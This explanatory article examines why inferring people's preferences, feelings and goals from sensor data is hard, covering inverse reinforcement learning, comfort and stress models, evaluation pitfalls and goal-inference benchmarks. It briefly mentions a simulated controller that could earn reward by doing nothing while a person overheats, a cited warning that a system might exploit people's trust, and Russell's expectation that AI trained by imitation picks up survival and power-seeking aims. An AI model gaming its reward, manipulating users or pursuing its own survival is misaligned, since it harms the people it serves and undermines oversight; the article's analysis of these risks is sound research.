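# Why inferring human preferences from sensor data is hard

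## What does it mean to infer a preference from sensor data?

Inferring preferences from sensor data means working out what people want from what cameras, microphones, wearables, phones and home sensors record about them. Researchers call it passive sensing when the devices collect this data without asking the person to do or say anything. Interest in such inference is largely practical. A factory robot can have the right tool ready if it can work out which part its human partner will fit next, and a home that could tell whether a resident was hungry or ill could help before anyone called out. A system that offers help or acts before anyone asks is called a proactive assistant.

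Several fields work on the problem, and they use the same words differently. In their review of the robotics literature, *Inferring Human Intent and Predicting Human Action in Human–Robot Collaboration*, Hoffman, Bhattacharjee and Nikolaidis (2024) observe that "intention" or "goal" can refer to a strategy, a choice of object or a preference. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) lists payoffs, values, goals, desires, utility function and reward function as names for preferences. This looseness matters because guessing which cup someone is about to reach for is very different from learning what they care about, yet both can go by the same name.

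### From signal to need

Suppose that at 2 a.m. a home's sensors record a kitchen light coming on, a fridge door opening and a raised heart rate from a resident's wristband. Working out what the resident wants, and then what she needs, takes a series of inferences, and each step can be interpreted in several ways.

| Link | Some readings of the 2 a.m. record |
|---|---|
| Signal | The resident is standing at the fridge; a housemate is at the fridge while she has a nightmare upstairs; the wristband has slipped |
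| Bodily or mental state | Hunger, low blood sugar, anxiety, fever, the effort of the stairs |
| Momentary goal | To eat, to fetch insulin or an ice pack, to find out why the fridge is humming |
| Preference | She would rather eat than lie awake; she would rather give up night eating and keeps failing; she has no settled ranking of the two |
| Broad need | Sleep, medical care, proper meals during the day, company, or nothing she lacks |

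These interpretations call for different responses. An assistant that concluded she likes night snacks would keep the fridge full, which is fine if she does but works against her if she is trying to break a habit. If she has diabetes and her blood sugar has fallen, she needs sugar at once and possibly a phone call. If the fridge is humming, she needs a repairman.

Errors also accumulate across the four steps from signal to need. As an illustration, if each step were right 80 per cent of the time and errors were independent, the whole chain would be right about 41 per cent of the time. Real errors are not independent, but the example shows why an accurate heart-rate sensor is not enough to infer reliably what somebody wants.

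Information can also usefully travel down the chain. Someone who knows that the resident takes insulin will read the raised heart rate differently. The usual formal tool for this is Bayesian inference, which combines a prior (what a system assumes about people before it sees data on this person) with how well each hypothesis explains the new evidence. Suppose a raised heart rate accompanies 90 per cent of the fridge visits caused by low blood sugar and 20 per cent of ordinary snack visits. If low blood sugar causes one in ten night visits in homes like this one, the 2 a.m. record implies a one-in-three chance that it caused that visit. If the figure is one in a hundred, the chance is only about 4 per cent, even though the sensor data is identical. Hoffman and colleagues list this sensitivity to assumed priors among the weaknesses of Bayesian methods.

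More sensors would remove some of the doubt. A kitchen camera would show who opened the fridge and what they took out, and a glucose monitor would measure her blood sugar. But neither would provide much evidence about whether, on reflection, she is glad she ate.

### Goals, preferences and needs

A goal is what a person is trying to achieve at the moment, such as finding the yoghurt, and it ends once they achieve it. A preference is a person's ranking of possible outcomes, and it holds across situations. Someone who ranks a full night's sleep above a late meal does so both at the supermarket and at a friend's dinner table. The same goal is consistent with many preferences, so even identifying the goal perfectly doesn't determine the preference. A need is something a person's life goes badly without, such as sleep, whether or not they currently want it.

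A person's revealed, stated and reflective preferences can contradict each other. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from what a person chooses. At 2 a.m., the resident's choice reveals a preference for cheesecake over bed. A stated preference is one she reports when asked, and over breakfast she might say that she wants to stop eating at night. Her reflective preference is the one she would endorse after informed thought, and it may differ from her stated one. For example, if a doctor told her that the habit does her no harm, she might happily keep it.

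Choices are weaker evidence of preferences than they seem. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that a system may mistake a person's error of judgement for a preference. It adds that satisfying people's short-term preferences could be a way to gain and exploit their trust, which they would later regret. A person may also have no ranking to reveal. According to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), people with competing aims must often choose between options that they cannot compare. On one account, they first narrow the field to the options that no other option beats, then pick among those by some secondary criterion, often with a degree of chance. An observer who records that pick as a ranking would be attributing to the person a preference they do not have.

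Asking people about their preferences avoids some of these problems but introduces others. People probably cannot fully express their preferences about broad matters, and *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* raises the possibility that they also lack adequate conscious access to them. A helpful system should arguably serve people's reflective preferences, but nobody observes these directly, because they concern what a person would think under conditions that usually do not hold.

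### What would count as the right answer

To know whether an inference works, a researcher needs ground truth, an independent answer to check it against. Ground truth for the signal is easy enough to get. They can check the wristband against a clinical electrocardiogram, and the contact sensor on the fridge door against a camera.

Only some bodily and mental states can be checked with a direct test. A blood test shows within minutes whether someone has low blood sugar. No comparable test exists for anxiety, so the researcher has to ask the person or observers, and then use one judgement as the standard for checking another.

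We can often check a guess about a momentary goal against what the person does next. If the resident takes out her insulin, injects it and goes back to bed, her actions support the guess that she came for her insulin. Experimenters can also assign a goal in advance. Even so, Hoffman and colleagues report that researchers usually use task success or another result of the collaboration as a proxy for correct reasoning about intentions. This proxy is imperfect, since a robot can hand over the right tool for the wrong reason. Hoffman and colleagues think directly measuring a person's internal state is difficult and perhaps impossible, but they still call for a robust way to assess the accuracy of intention inferences.

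No single event settles what a person prefers. A researcher can collect more choices to learn the revealed preference, ask more questions to learn the stated one, or invite the person to think it over to get closer to the reflective one, but when these disagree, somebody has to decide which one counts. In *Theory of Mind and Preference Learning at the Interface of Cognitive Science*, a review of how people and machines attribute mental states, Langley, Cirstea and colleagues (2022) report an argument that human judges are probably unavoidable here. If an automatic signal could score how well a system had inferred a preference, developers could solve the hard part by training the system on that signal. The review also describes a competition built on this reasoning, in which programs carry out deliberately vague tasks in the game Minecraft, such as making a waterfall and taking a scenic picture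 of it, and people evaluate the results. Human evaluation is workable for tasks like these, but the natural judge of a person's private preferences is that person, whose own access to them is in doubt.

Needs are even harder to infer. A person needs something if their life goes badly without it, and that may take months or years to show. It also has to be judged against a life in which they had it, which nobody can record. Somebody must also decide what counts as "badly", and a longer recording won't settle that.

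### Computing a reward from behaviour

Computer scientists pose the question formally using a few terms. A state, *s*, is the situation at a given moment, including the hour, what is in the fridge and how hungry the resident is. (This is broader than the bodily or mental state in the chain above.) An action, *a*, is something she can do in that state, such as eating or going back to bed. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, the action she takes or the probability of each action. A reward function, *R(s, a)*, gives each state or action a number for how good it is for her.

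In reinforcement learning, the programmer supplies the reward function and the machine searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's observed behaviour and computes the reward function they seem to be pursuing. One simple version would take two months of records from the kitchen, propose many candidate reward functions, work out what a person pursuing each one would do, and keep the candidates whose predictions resemble the records. If the person eats on most nights when she wakes, the remaining candidates will mostly assign a higher reward to eating than to going back to bed.

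That procedure depends entirely on a human model, the assumed link between a person's preferences and their behaviour, including their mistakes. If the model assumes that she chooses well, the night eating is evidence that she prefers cheesecake, but under a model that allows for lapses, the same nights could be interpreted quite differently. The method also does not yield a unique answer. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) notes that inverse reinforcement learning cannot recover the exact reward function. The function is not identifiable, meaning that even unlimited data of the given kind would not determine it.

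Evidence of preferences can include more than a list of actions. Langley and colleagues describe work that infers preferences from how people leave their surroundings. For example, a fragile vase intact on a table suggests that someone cares about it. In the kitchen, a padlock on the biscuit tin would be stronger evidence than another month of fridge openings.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that inverse reinforcement learning treats facts about what people do as instructions for what a machine should do. If someone opens the fridge every night, it does not follow that anyone should fill it for them. I think this is right about revealed preferences. A system aimed at reflective preferences would partly avoid the problem, but behaviour would then be one clue among several, and the computation alone would no longer give the answer.

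### Russell's proposal and what came of it

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known case for learning preferences from behaviour. He introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 1998, and in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) he proposed three principles: a machine's only objective is to realise human preferences as fully as possible, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. He and his colleagues formalised the idea in assistance games, mathematical models in which a machine serves a person whose reward function it does not know.

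The third principle does not mean that passive sensing is enough. Langley and colleagues take "behaviour" to include what people say. *ai and uncertainty*, an article in Skeptic magazine, reports that Russell told its author in autumn 2022 that an uncertain machine can work with people instead of "just watching from above".

Russell named two major difficulties when Quanta Magazine profiled the programme on 30 January 2020. First, human behaviour is so far from rational that reconstructing the preferences behind it could be very hard, especially because people pursue long-term, medium-term and immediate goals at once. Second, preferences change, both over a lifetime and within minutes, with moods or circumstances that a machine might miss. The resident in the kitchen may be eating against her own wishes, and by breakfast she may no longer want what she wanted at 2 a.m. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning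 pioneer at the University of Montreal, told the magazine that deep learning could achieve what Russell had in mind, but that this needed more research. Demonstrations at the time were modest. In one, a robot in Texas watched a person set a table and needed several examples to work out whether the fork belonged to the left of the plate or on one particular spot.

Those remarks are more than six years old and predate today's language models, so they are poor evidence of what machines can do now. But Russell's later work leaves both difficulties open. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he points to versions of the assistance game that allow for people who are imperfectly rational or do not know their own preferences, and he lists changing preferences among the important unsolved problems. The 2026 paper by Abdel Sadek and colleagues, including Russell, studies people who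 are still finding out what they like, such as a film viewer who tries several genres before settling on thrillers. An observer who can assume only that the person's average regret per choice shrinks towards zero can learn at most which action is best for that person, not how much better it is than the rest. Stronger assumptions about how the person chooses allow the observer to learn more. These results are proofs about idealised learners and do not involve sensor data.

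Russell also told the Hindustan Times, in *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, that around 2020 researchers turned from building rational agents, the framework in which he made his proposal, to imitating people. He expects the resulting systems to acquire human objectives such as staying alive and gaining power. Acquiring the objectives of people in general differs from learning what one resident wants and serving it. His remedy is much the same as before. According to ERR Novaator's *TI pioneer*, an interview in Estonian, he still favours a system that is never fully certain of its objective.

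Bengio's own research went in another direction. Observer's *Yoshua Bengio Wants to Curb the Technology He Helped Usher In* (July 2025) quoted him as saying that researchers still did not know how to make sure AI systems follow instructions and do not harm people. His nonprofit, LawZero, is working on a system that explains and predicts, and its predictions could be used to block harmful actions. More recently, he told CBS News in *We're racing towards huge dangers* that AI companies do not really know how to deal with misalignment, and that LawZero had turned to shorter-term goals.

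*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out a technical plan that separates the fact that someone made a claim from whether the claim is true, and treats expressions of goals as evidence to explain. Under this plan, "I want to stop eating at night" would enter the data as something the resident said, and her actual preference would remain a hypothesis with a probability attached. The paper specifies what a method for sorting claims from observations must achieve, but does not yet provide a finished algorithm.

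## What can sensors tell about how a person feels?

Inferring what a person needs from sensor data starts with inferring the state of their body or mind from a device's reading. Whether someone is too warm is about the easiest such state to study. Engineers understand how bodies lose heat, people can easily say whether they want the room cooler, and few have a reason to lie about it. Even so, sensors detect it much less reliably than one might expect, and most of the reasons also apply to stress and emotion.

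### Is this person too warm?

Building engineers usually estimate comfort with the predicted mean vote (PMV), a formula that P. O. Fanger derived from climate-chamber experiments with 1,396 people, most of them students. Its six inputs are air temperature, heat radiating from surrounding surfaces, air speed, humidity, clothing and the heat the body produces. The formula uses these to calculate the body's heat balance, then predicts the average rating a group of people in that room would give on a seven-point scale from cold (−3) through neutral (0) to hot (+3).

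*Analysis of the accuracy on PMV* (Cheung, Schiavon and colleagues, 2019) compared the PMV formula's predictions with what occupants of real buildings reported feeling. It used the ASHRAE Global Thermal Comfort Database II, which holds about 107,000 records from more than 50 field studies. Of those records, 56,771 had both a reported sensation and a PMV value. The formula gave the right point on the scale 34 per cent of the time and missed by about one point on average. In homes it was right 25 per cent of the time. When it predicted "cold", only 7 per cent of people reported feeling cold, half the rate expected from picking one of the seven points at random.

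The result looks even worse when compared with a cruder method, which is to guess "neutral" every time without any sensor data. That would have been right about 41 per cent of the time, because 23,035 of the 56,771 reports were "neutral".

Fanger designed the formula to predict the average of a group, so some error is expected for individuals, who differ even in the same room. But Cheung and colleagues also checked group averages, and found that the average report rose by only 0.41 points for each one-point rise in the prediction. People felt roughly neutral over a much wider range of conditions than the formula implies. *Evaluation of the accuracy of PMV and its several revised models* tested the formula on 41,977 records from the Chinese Thermal Comfort Database and found that it was right 41.2 per cent of the time in air-conditioned buildings and 31.9 per cent in buildings running without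 heating or cooling.

The formula makes errors partly because two of its six inputs, clothing and bodily heat production, are hard to measure outside a laboratory, so researchers often fill in a typical value. Cheung and colleagues think adaptation matters more. People take off a jumper, open a window or get used to a warm flat, and the formula doesn't account for any of this. They suggest that it did worst in homes because people have the most freedom to adjust there. A simple model they built from air temperature alone was more accurate than the formula on this database, but it had an advantage because it was built from the same data.

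### Learning one person's answers

Instead of applying a general formula, a system can learn from the individual. Most systems that infer a state from sensors follow the same steps as *Personal comfort models* (Kim, Zhou and colleagues, 2018). The researchers gave 38 office workers in northern California chairs with built-in heating strips and fans. The chairs logged their settings every 20 seconds, and three times a day the workers answered a short survey on whether they would prefer to be warmer, cooler or neither.

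The researchers cut the continuous record into windows covering the last hour, four hours, day and week before each answer. They summarised each window with numbers called features, such as how often the person had switched on the heating. Together with the indoor climate, the weather, clothing, the time and the ventilation settings, these features made 67 variables. The survey answer was the label, the output that an algorithm should learn to reproduce. They trained six algorithms on part of each worker's data and tested them on the rest.

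Researchers in this field call the survey answer a thermal preference, but it concerns the next few minutes, so it is closer to a momentary goal than to a lasting preference.

The "accuracy" that Kim and colleagues report is the area under the curve (AUC), which is roughly the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen moment when the person wanted, for example, cooling than to one when they did not. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Four workers never asked for any change, so there was nothing for a model to learn. For the other 34, the median was 0.73, compared with about 0.51 for PMV and a second standard model, and individual scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.96. The 0.73 uses whichever algorithm did best for each worker, chosen after seeing the results, which inflates the figure somewhat. Without that selection, the median was 0.68.

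Records of how people used the chair reached 0.69 on their own, nearly as much as all the data together. This suggests that observing what people do is useful, since turning on a seat heater is close to saying that one is cold. But Tartarini, Schiavon and colleagues (2022) point out in *Personal comfort models based on a 6-month experiment* that some of these workers heated their chairs to ease back pain.

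Tartarini and colleagues followed 20 people in Singapore for 180 days. The participants wore a smartwatch with two added temperature sensors, one against the wrist and one facing outwards, and answered questions on its screen about six times a day. The models predicted their answers with a median score of 0.78 on a measure equivalent to accuracy, but scores ranged from 0.56 for one participant to 0.99 for another. Some people are easy to predict because their answers hardly vary. One participant wanted to be cooler 98 per cent of the time, so guessing "cooler" every time would almost always be right, even without sensor data.

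Both studies still relied on asking people how they felt. Kim's models needed an average of a little over 60 survey answers per person before their performance stabilized, and Tartarini's needed 250 to 300.

PMV predicts how warm or cool people feel, but the surveys asked what they wanted, so both teams also had to decide how warm someone must feel before they want cooling. Kim and colleagues assumed that anyone more than half a point from neutral wants a change, while Tartarini and colleagues set the threshold at one and a half points. Neither threshold comes from the sensors, and some people like feeling warm. Even in this simple case, inferring what people want from how they feel requires an assumption about them.

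### How a test can flatter a model

Suppose ten people wear wristbands, and five of them report stress nearly every time they are asked while the other five almost never do. If researchers pool everyone's data and split it randomly into a training set and a test set, a model can learn to recognise each wearer by resting heart rate and repeat that person's usual answer. It will score close to 100 per cent without learning anything about stress, and will do no better than guessing on an eleventh person. To measure how well a model works on new people, researchers have to keep all of each person's data in either the training set or the test set.

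A system meant to get to know its owner can fairly train on the owner's past data, but it should be tested on later data. Kim and colleagues instead split each worker's answers randomly into halves. An answer from eleven in the morning could end up in the training half and one from three that afternoon in the test half, with the same weather, clothes and perhaps head cold influencing both. That makes the test easier than predicting the worker's answers a month later.

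Ihianle, Manu and colleagues (2026), in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, ran the stricter kind of test. They combined a public dataset of 14 people, whose sensors recorded heart rate, skin temperature at the wrist and ankle, and air temperature near the body, with readings from a nearby weather station. They kept each person's answers in time order, trained three algorithms on the first 70 per cent, chose among them using the next 10 per cent, and tested on the last 20 per cent.

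The mean accuracy of their best version was 0.72, which looks much like the earlier results. But accuracy is a poor measure when one answer dominates, so they also computed Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of predictions that match the person's answers, and p_e is the share that would match by chance, given how often the model and the person use each answer. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For one participant, accuracy was 0.89 and kappa was 0.00. A model would get the same figures by always predicting the answer that a person gives 89 per cent of the time. In the best version, kappa averaged about 0.12 across all 14 participants and was 0.11 or lower for nine of them.

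| Study | People modelled | Test data | Typical score | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 34 | Random halves of each person's answers | AUC 0.73 | Guessing scores 0.5 |
| Tartarini and colleagues | 20 | Random samples of each person's answers | 0.78 | 58 per cent of all answers were "no change" |
| Ihianle and colleagues | 14 | The last fifth of each person's answers | Accuracy 0.72, kappa about 0.12 | Chance gives a kappa of 0 |

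The studies differ in climate, devices and people, so the table does not isolate the effect of the split. It does show that "about 75 per cent accurate" means little without a baseline. In the best version tested by Ihianle and colleagues, accuracy ranged from 0.39 to 0.89 across participants, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the predictions as consistent. Most of the variation was between people, and their statistical tests found no significant difference between the algorithms, or between versions with and without weather data.

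They then used the predictions to train controllers that choose temperature changes. A controller's reward rose with the predicted probability that the person now wanted no change, and fell with the size and frequency of its adjustments. The dataset contained no indoor temperatures or thermostat settings, so all this took place in simulation and nobody experienced the temperature changes. A controller trained this way can act on the predictor's errors. If the predictor always expects "no change", the controller can earn a high reward by doing nothing even when the person is too hot.

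### Stress and other emotions

Stress is harder to infer than how hot someone feels, because it has no comparable physical model. Researchers start from signals such as heart rate and skin conductance (how well the skin carries a small current; sweating increases it), but climbing stairs, drinking coffee, excitement and fear all affect these signals.

Many smartwatches nevertheless display a stress score. Garmin computes one mainly from heart rate and the variation in time between beats. In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data in a Large Student Sample* (2025), Siepe, Fried and colleagues compared such scores with the reports of nearly 800 students, who wore Garmin watches for three months and answered short questionnaires several times a day. For most students, the stress score had little or no relation to the stress they reported. The watch data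 matched their reports somewhat better for tiredness and clearly better for sleep. A likely explanation is that the stress score tracks bodily arousal, which people sometimes feel as stress and sometimes as enjoyment or effort. Careless answers are a less likely explanation, because they would have spoiled the sleep results too.

In studies of people using search engines, too, the meaning of a signal depends on what the person is doing. *SenseSeek Dataset* (Ji, Hettiachchi and colleagues, 2025) reviews work in which one team linked heart rate to a searcher's interest in a page while another linked it to frustration. How the person searches may also matter. To study this, Ji and colleagues had 20 people search in a laboratory, typing some queries and speaking others, reading some results and listening to others, while consumer-grade devices recorded skin conductance, brain activity, pupils,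 gaze and movement.

The test left out topics, such as war and politics, that might stir up feelings of their own. It also included four-second pauses between stages so that the body's slow reaction to one would not run into the next. A wristband worn in ordinary life has to record without these controls.

More recent systems interpret sensor logs with large language models, which can apply general knowledge about people. *GLOSS* (Choube, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of language models that answer plain-English questions about phone and watch data by writing and running code. The system answered test questions with 87.93 per cent accuracy, compared with 29.31 per cent for a common alternative that retrieves relevant passages of text. A typical question is which apps someone was using when their heart rate passed 120, and the log contains the answer. Users can also ask why a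 person reported high stress on Monday evening. The system can produce a plausible explanation from the log, but the accuracy figure does not show that such explanations are true.

*PULSE* (Wang, Nepal and colleagues, 2026) tested a language model on harder predictions, closer to what a helpful assistant would need to know. The model had to predict whether a person wanted to change how they were feeling, and whether they were available to engage with support. The data came from 50 cancer survivors, who completed 4,112 short surveys while their phones recorded movement, location, screen use and sleep timing. The model had eight tools for inspecting the phone data, comparing it with what was usual for that person and looking up earlier cases with known outcomes.

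The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the success rate over the possible answers, so guessing on a yes-or-no question scores 0.5. For availability, the system reached 0.713 without the short diary entry that participants wrote at the time and 0.722 with it. For the wish to feel different, it reached 0.651 without the entry and 0.743 with it. Phone data apparently captures much of whether someone is busy. It is less useful for predicting whether they want their mood to change, where adding the diary entry helped a good deal.

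These figures may not hold for the moments that matter most. Wang and colleagues could score only moments when the person had filled in the survey, because the survey supplied the labels. In some groups of patients, mood predicts whether they will answer the next prompt. The test then leaves out people who stop answering because they feel wretched, and they may be the ones a proactive assistant should notice.

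### Can a camera read the answer off a face?

Facial expressions, like heartbeats, are ambiguous signs of emotion, though people often assume that each emotion has its own expression. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019), a review by scientists who had previously disagreed about the question, found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But the link varies a great deal between cultures, between situations and within one person. People also scowl when they are concentrating or hear a bad joke, so detecting a scowl on camera is not enough to show that someone is angry.

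Others think this is too pessimistic. In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), Cowen, Keltner and colleagues used neural networks to analyse 6 million videos from 144 countries. They found that particular expressions tended to appear in the same kinds of situation, and about 70 per cent of this pattern held across 12 regions of the world. This is good evidence that expressions are not arbitrary. But nobody asked the people in the videos how they felt, and even with a pattern across millions of clips, inferences about one resident on one night can often be wrong. For inferring how an individual feels, the two papers are less opposed than they seem, because both are consistent with treating a facial expression as evidence whose strength depends on the situation and the person.

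### New people, devices and years

A product has to work for people who took no part in its development. The best-known evidence that this is hard comes from GLOBEM, a 2022 benchmark for detecting depression from phone and wearable data. Wang and colleagues report that it tested 18 algorithms on four long-term datasets, and that many results fell to near chance when a model was trained on one dataset and tested on another. They also cite research on mood in several countries, where models did poorly in countries they weren't trained on and much better after researchers adapted them to each country. Pooling datasets helped only in some cases.

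GLOBEM predates the current generation of models, so on its own it is weak evidence of what is possible in 2026. But the causes of the failures remain, and they affect even activity recognition, the task of telling activities such as walking and cycling apart. *Foundation Models Defining A New Era In Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (Bian, Liu and colleagues, 2026) surveys 132 papers on newer approaches to this task, excluding those that use cameras. The same movement produces different signals depending on a person's build and gait, where and how tightly they wear the device, their clothes and the make of the sensor. One person's signals also drift as they get tired or shift the strap. Adapting a model to each user deals with some of this variation, but usually requires new labels and repeated retraining.

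Cutting the record into windows is also difficult because activities nest inside each other. Reaching is part of opening a fridge, which is part of making a meal, which may be part of a nightly routine. A window of a few seconds captures the reach but is too short to show the routine, while longer windows blur the transitions between activities. Bian and colleagues list higher-level intent among the things that such methods struggle to capture, so research on momentary goals has turned to wearable cameras.

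The main recent response is the foundation model, a large model that learns general patterns from a great deal of data and is then adapted to particular tasks. For sensors, developers usually hide stretches of an unlabelled recording and train the model to fill them in. To do that well, it has to learn how bodies normally behave, for instance how heart rate takes time to rise when a person starts climbing. The hidden stretches serve as the correct answers, so nobody has to label anything at this stage, and developers can use millions of hours of recordings from ordinary customers. They then need only a small labelled set for the final task.

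Google and Apple published three such models in 2025, each addressing a different weakness. Google's LSM-2 learned from recordings with gaps, which are normal because people charge their watches or take them off to shower. It treats real gaps much like the artificial ones used in training, so it works better when a sensor drops out. SensorLM, also from Google, paired nearly 60 million hours of wearable data with automatically written descriptions. As a result, users can search recordings in words, and the model can name activities for which it has had no labelled examples. Apple's model used data on daily behaviour, such as steps, gait and sleep, instead of the raw signal. Across 57 health-related tasks, it did especially well on those tied to behaviour, and combining it with a model of the raw data improved its results further.

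These gains address problems that held the field back for years. A model trained on data from 100,000 people starts with a far better prior for the next person than one trained on data from 14. Bian and colleagues regard foundation models as a coherent answer to gaps in the data, mixed devices and scarce labels, but still list personalisation as an open challenge. The gains are largest where someone can check the answer, as with an activity or a diagnosis. For feelings, pretraining reduces the number of labels a developer needs but does not make those labels more accurate. Even if a raised heart rate at night usually follows a bad dream, that pattern does not show whether this resident had one tonight.

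### Where the errors come from

When a model gets someone's state wrong, the cause may be a bad sensor reading, a missing fact about the situation or a wrong label. Published accuracy figures don't separate these causes, though each needs a different fix.

Better devices and data handling can prevent or remove many bad readings. Tartarini and colleagues used the difference between their two temperature sensors to spot watches that people were not wearing properly, and discarded 73 per cent of one participant's answers as a result. They also excluded answers given outdoors, during exercise or just after a change of setting. They kept 13,073 of 22,212 answers. These exclusions are sound for studying comfort at a desk, but a home system cannot exclude the moments when its user has just come in from a run.

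Missing facts are harder to deal with because more data helps only if it is the right data. The diary entry in the study of cancer survivors made it considerably easier to infer what people wanted. But Tartarini and colleagues found that adding a person's clothing, activity and recent temperatures did not always improve predictions and sometimes made them worse, and hours of weather data helped little for Ihianle's 14 participants. New data is useful when it distinguishes between the remaining explanations, as a glucose reading would for the resident at the fridge.

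The labels are the most awkward source of error, since in nearly all of this work the label is what somebody reported. People answer in a hurry, round their feelings to the nearest option and grow tired of being asked. A little arithmetic shows the effect. Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether someone is anxious, and suppose that people's reports are right with probability r, that the model is right about the actual state with probability a, and that the two err independently. The model will then agree with the reports in this share of cases:

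agreement = a·r + (1 − a)(1 − r)

If people's reports of their feelings are right 90 per cent of the time, a flawless model tested against them scores only 90 per cent, and a model that is right 90 per cent of the time scores 82 per cent. So a mediocre score may be partly due to errors in the reports, and some systems may be more accurate than their scores.

The opposite can happen too, because mistakes are rarely independent. Someone who thinks of herself as calm may report calm through months of tension. A model trained on her answers will learn to predict "calm" from her heartbeat when she is tense, and will score well for it. Researchers cannot identify her actual state from such data without some further assumption about how she answers. They can estimate how erratic reports are by asking the same question again a few minutes later, but this will not expose an error she makes both times.

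## Can current AI models tell what a person is trying to do?

A guess about someone's goal is easier to check than a guess about their feelings. AI models can often name the person's goal in a first-person video if someone has already trimmed it to the relevant half-minute. They are less reliable at deciding when to offer help and at recognizing a chance to act on something they recorded days earlier.

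### Naming the goal

WAGIBench, which researchers at Meta released in October 2025, directly tests whether AI models can infer a person's goals. The aim is an assistant in smart glasses that works out what the wearer will ask for before they ask (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025, *Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents*). A "goal" here is something the wearer might want a digital assistant to do, such as set a timer, send a message or add bread to a shopping list. About two-thirds of the goals are searches. These goals differ slightly from what the wearer is trying to do. For example, someone rubbing at a stained carpet is trying to clean it, but the goal in the dataset is to search for how to remove a stain.

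The researchers prepared 165 scripts, each with a situation and a goal, and had people act them out so that the true goal in each recording would be known. In one script, the participant puts an object in the recycling bin, then turns to a different kind of object and wants to find out whether it is recyclable. The 348 participants wore camera glasses and often repeated a script on different days. Three raters checked each recording for quality. The final dataset has 3,477 recordings, which average 30 seconds.

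Each recording comes with four kinds of context:

- video from the glasses
- a transcript of any speech
- the contents of seven phone apps, including the calendar, messages and notes
- a history of up to five earlier recordings of the same person, which the researchers turned into written descriptions

Usually only some of this is relevant. A calendar entry about a board game tomorrow evening may explain why someone is looking at a shelf of games, but the same phone also holds a lot of unrelated data.

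The researchers first gave the models multiple-choice questions, each with four possible goals. They also gave 584 of these questions to people who had never seen the data. When the wrong options were quite different from the right one, people chose correctly 97 per cent of the time and the best model 91 per cent. When the wrong options resembled the right one, people scored 93 per cent and the best model 84 per cent. All the clips in this comparison were fairly clear cases. The researchers had picked recordings whose raters agreed closely, and left out any that depended on app data or history, because people found those too complicated to read through.

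Multiple-choice questions also make the goal easier to identify. If the options are drawing tutorials, hand lotion, a Dutch translation and a fact about Tupac, a model only needs to recognise the coloured pencils to choose the tutorials. A real assistant has no such list, so Veerabadran and colleagues also asked models to name the goal in their own words. A separate language model compared each answer with the script and scored it 1 for very relevant, 0.5 for borderline or 0 for irrelevant. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, averaged 0.55. The researchers describe this as producing relevant goals 55 per cent of the time, but because borderline answers count towards the average, the share of very relevant answers could be lower.

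Some of the shortfall comes from ambiguity in the clips. In the clip for one multiple-choice question, a participant picks up a shirt and examines it. According to the script, she wants to know how to hand-wash delicate clothes. Every model instead chose a reminder to fold the laundry, and so did one of the three people who answered. The video fits both goals, so a better model might not do better on that clip.

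### What extra information adds

The researchers then tested how much each kind of input contributes. They compared video alone with video plus speech, app data or history, using recordings where the added information was relevant. The added information raised scores by up to 35 per cent on the multiple-choice questions and up to 30 per cent when models named the goal themselves. For example, a model that saw only the video of someone getting ready for bed suggested searching for lamp designs. When it also had the history, which showed that this person had played white noise at bedtime before, it suggested a relaxation exercise, which the judging model accepted.

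Speech helped more than app data or history. The researchers suspected that the models had trouble finding the relevant facts in app data and history among the irrelevant ones, so they gave the models only the relevant parts. Scores rose by up to another 12 per cent for app data and 5.6 per cent for history. The largest models gained least, since they were already better at ignoring irrelevant data. This suggests that better models can use more data for this task, as long as the data contains the answer.

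The benefit from speech is less impressive than it looks, because some participants more or less said what they wanted. In one clip, someone says they should look for a chiropractor online and make an appointment. In another, a participant going through a to-do list wonders aloud how to file taxes. Recognizing overheard requests like these would be useful in a product, but it is much easier than working out what a silent person wants.

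WAGIBench differs from daily life in other ways. The participants were following instructions, so they had one goal at a time and did not change their minds halfway through. Language models generated synthetic app data to protect privacy. The researchers trimmed 155 hours of acceptable video to 29 by cutting everything off-script, which removed most of the time in which a wearer would want nothing from an assistant. They acknowledge that the benchmark assumes the user starts every interaction.

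The published scores are also getting old. Stanford AIMS Lab's *WAGIBench* page lists results for eight models that named goals freely on 2,921 of the recordings. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored highest, at 0.467. All the models in both sets of results date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so neither set measures the models of late 2026. Larger models did better within each model family in Meta's tests, and newer ones would probably beat 0.55.

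The automatic judging is also imperfect. Meta's researchers found that their judging model agreed with human raters on about 77 per cent of comparisons between answers, roughly as often as the raters agreed with each other. But the Stanford page includes an answer that received full marks for suggesting that the wearer check a lottery ticket. The wearer had just taken a fish-oil supplement, and the scripted goal was a daily reminder to take it. A gain of a few points on this benchmark may therefore mean little.

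Other tests also suggest that a model needs more than an understanding of a scene to help someone in it. *LifeEval*, a benchmark, tested 26 models on 4,075 question-and-answer pairs about assisting people with everyday tasks and found substantial problems with giving timely and adaptive help.

### Knowing when to speak

An assistant that runs all day has to decide for itself when to speak. The EgoProactive challenge, held at a 2026 workshop on wearable AI, tested this skill separately. Each model received an opening question from a person, then first-person video of that person carrying out a task with several steps, such as drawing. After each segment of about eight seconds, the model had to interrupt with a short remark or stay silent. The organisers released 700 practice videos covering 135 tasks and kept the test videos hidden.

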